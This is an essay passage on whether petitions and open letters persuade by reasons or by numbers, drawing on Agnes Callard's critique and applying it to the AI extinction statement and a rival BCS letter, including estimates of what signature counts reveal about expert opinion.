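Some philosophers think that nobody should try to persuade people with a list of names. In 2019 Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, explained in The New York Times why she had refused to sign a petition against barring philosophers from speaking because of their views on sex and gender. She objected to petitions in general, and didn't say that she disagreed with this one.

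*Philosopher* (2019), a post by the biologist Jerry Coyne on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes the core of an argument about petitions by his Chicago colleague Callard. A petition states a position and then lists people who endorse it, so readers are persuaded partly by their number and standing. Callard accepts that it isn't always wrong to believe something because many people do. But even if they are right, their agreement doesn't explain why the claim is true, which is what an inquisitive person wants to know. She writes that an "arsenal of experts" is "about as conducive to conversation as a firing squad", whereas a single expert can answer questions.

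In further remarks quoted in The Faculty Lounge's *Should Philosophers Sign Petitions or Open Letters?* (2019), Callard compares a philosopher who persuades by majority or authority to a doctor who uses an unsound procedure. She also thinks that removing the signatures from a petition would leave an argument, which people could answer with a counterargument instead of "counterpetitioning".

This objection applies more strongly to the extinction statement than to the petition Callard refused to sign, because without its signatures the statement is a single assertion with no argument for it. Coyne's first reply, that petitions usually give readers reasons to consider, doesn't apply here.

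His second reply is that numbers and expertise matter. A call to cut emissions carries more weight from 100 climatologists than from one, and a conclusion deserves more thought if 100 philosophers reach it for slightly different reasons. This holds to the extent that their judgements are independent. Coyne adds that it is easy to dismiss one person as a crackpot but hard to dismiss the best minds in a field. This point requires only that some leading experts hold the view, so it depends much less on their judgements being independent.

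The law professor's Faculty Lounge post argues that Callard overlooks the value of consensus. Medicine depends on it, and one of the most important facts about climate change is that more than 90 per cent of climate scientists think humans are causing it. But that figure is a share of a field, which nobody can get by counting signatures, so the argument supports surveys much better than it supports petitions.

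In The Outline's *We the undersigned would like philosophy to remain quite useless*, Tom Whyman accepts that many people believing something is no argument for it, but he thinks their belief can still be relevant information for someone weighing the arguments. A reader of UO Matters' *Why professors shouldn’t sign petitions* (2019) commented that people often sign to draw attention to a minority view, without implying that most people share it. Many signers of the pause letter described their own motives in much the same way.

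Callard discussed a different petition with her critics in the comments on *A reply to Agnes Callard*. She asked how trying to persuade someone that an action is right differs from giving them an incentive to do it, and admitted that she could not adequately explain the difference. One commenter proposed that persuasion changes a person's beliefs about the world, while an incentive changes the world itself.

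People use the extinction statement in both ways. Someone who shows the list to a doubter and says "look who agrees" is using names in place of reasons, and Callard's criticism applies. Ana, however, already had reasons for her view of AI when she saw Ben's name, and the list only made it less risky to state them. Mohan Matthen, a philosopher whom Leiter Reports (2017) quotes on an earlier controversy, called petitions "faintly ridiculous" and ineffective, but was distressed that so many philosophers were afraid to say what they thought. A public list is one of the few ways to reduce that fear, though a crude one.

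Another comment in the thread offers a fair test for any attempt to persuade, which is whether the argument would be weaker if its conclusion were false. A list passes only if it would have been shorter, or its signatories less distinguished, had its claim been false. The extinction statement clearly passes as evidence that some leading researchers are worried. It passes weakly as evidence that extinction is a real danger, because researchers who share a mistaken argument would have signed too.

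Callard's contrast between one expert and an arsenal also suggests a good way to use a list. Ng used the signatures to choose people to question one at a time, which started a conversation.

### When the other side has a list too

Counterpetitions are common. Whyman describes a letter to The Times in June 2019 from 30 academics, led by the philosopher Kathleen Stock, who objected to rules about trans students' pronouns. More than 5,000 university professionals then signed a counterpetition. The extinction statement drew a similar response in July 2023, when BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. More than 1,300 people signed it.

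The two lists are compatible, since some experts can be worried while others are not. Together they show only that experts are divided. The Center's list refutes the claim that nobody who understands computing fears extinction, and the BCS letter would refute the claim that everyone does.

The division could be almost any size, and adding the BCS list barely narrows the range. Even if all 1,300 BCS signers belonged to the field of 20,000 AI researchers and nobody signed against their own opinion, the minimum share agreeing with the extinction statement would stay at about 1.6 per cent, and the 1,300 opponents would lower the maximum only from 100 to 93.5 per cent.

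Comparing the lengths of the lists doesn't help unless the two sides are equally likely to sign. Suppose 300 people in a field sign one statement and 1,200 sign a rival one. Support for the first statement is 20 per cent of the field if both sides sign at the same rate, 50 per cent if opponents are four times as likely to sign, and 80 per cent if they are 16 times as likely. Stock's opponents outnumbered her group by more than 160 to one, but the two efforts weren't comparable, because her group was 30 people writing to a newspaper together and her opponents were thousands of people joining a petition.

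A rival list weakens the pressure that Callard describes. A reader who sees eminent people on both sides can't just defer to the names and has more reason to ask what each side's case is. A rival list also creates common knowledge of its own. A researcher who thinks the fear of extinction is silly, and who has kept quiet since Hinton and Bengio signed, learns that others share that view.

The same division can run through a single company. On the day Pacing the Frontier appeared, Mark Zuckerberg argued that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous course, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. His chief scientist, Zhao, had signed the statement. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by September several executives agreed that the industry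 needed a coordinated slowdown, while others objected to the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. Zuckerberg and Zhao's disagreement is enough to prove that Meta's leadership was divided in July, but finding out how the rest of Meta's researchers were divided would have required asking them.
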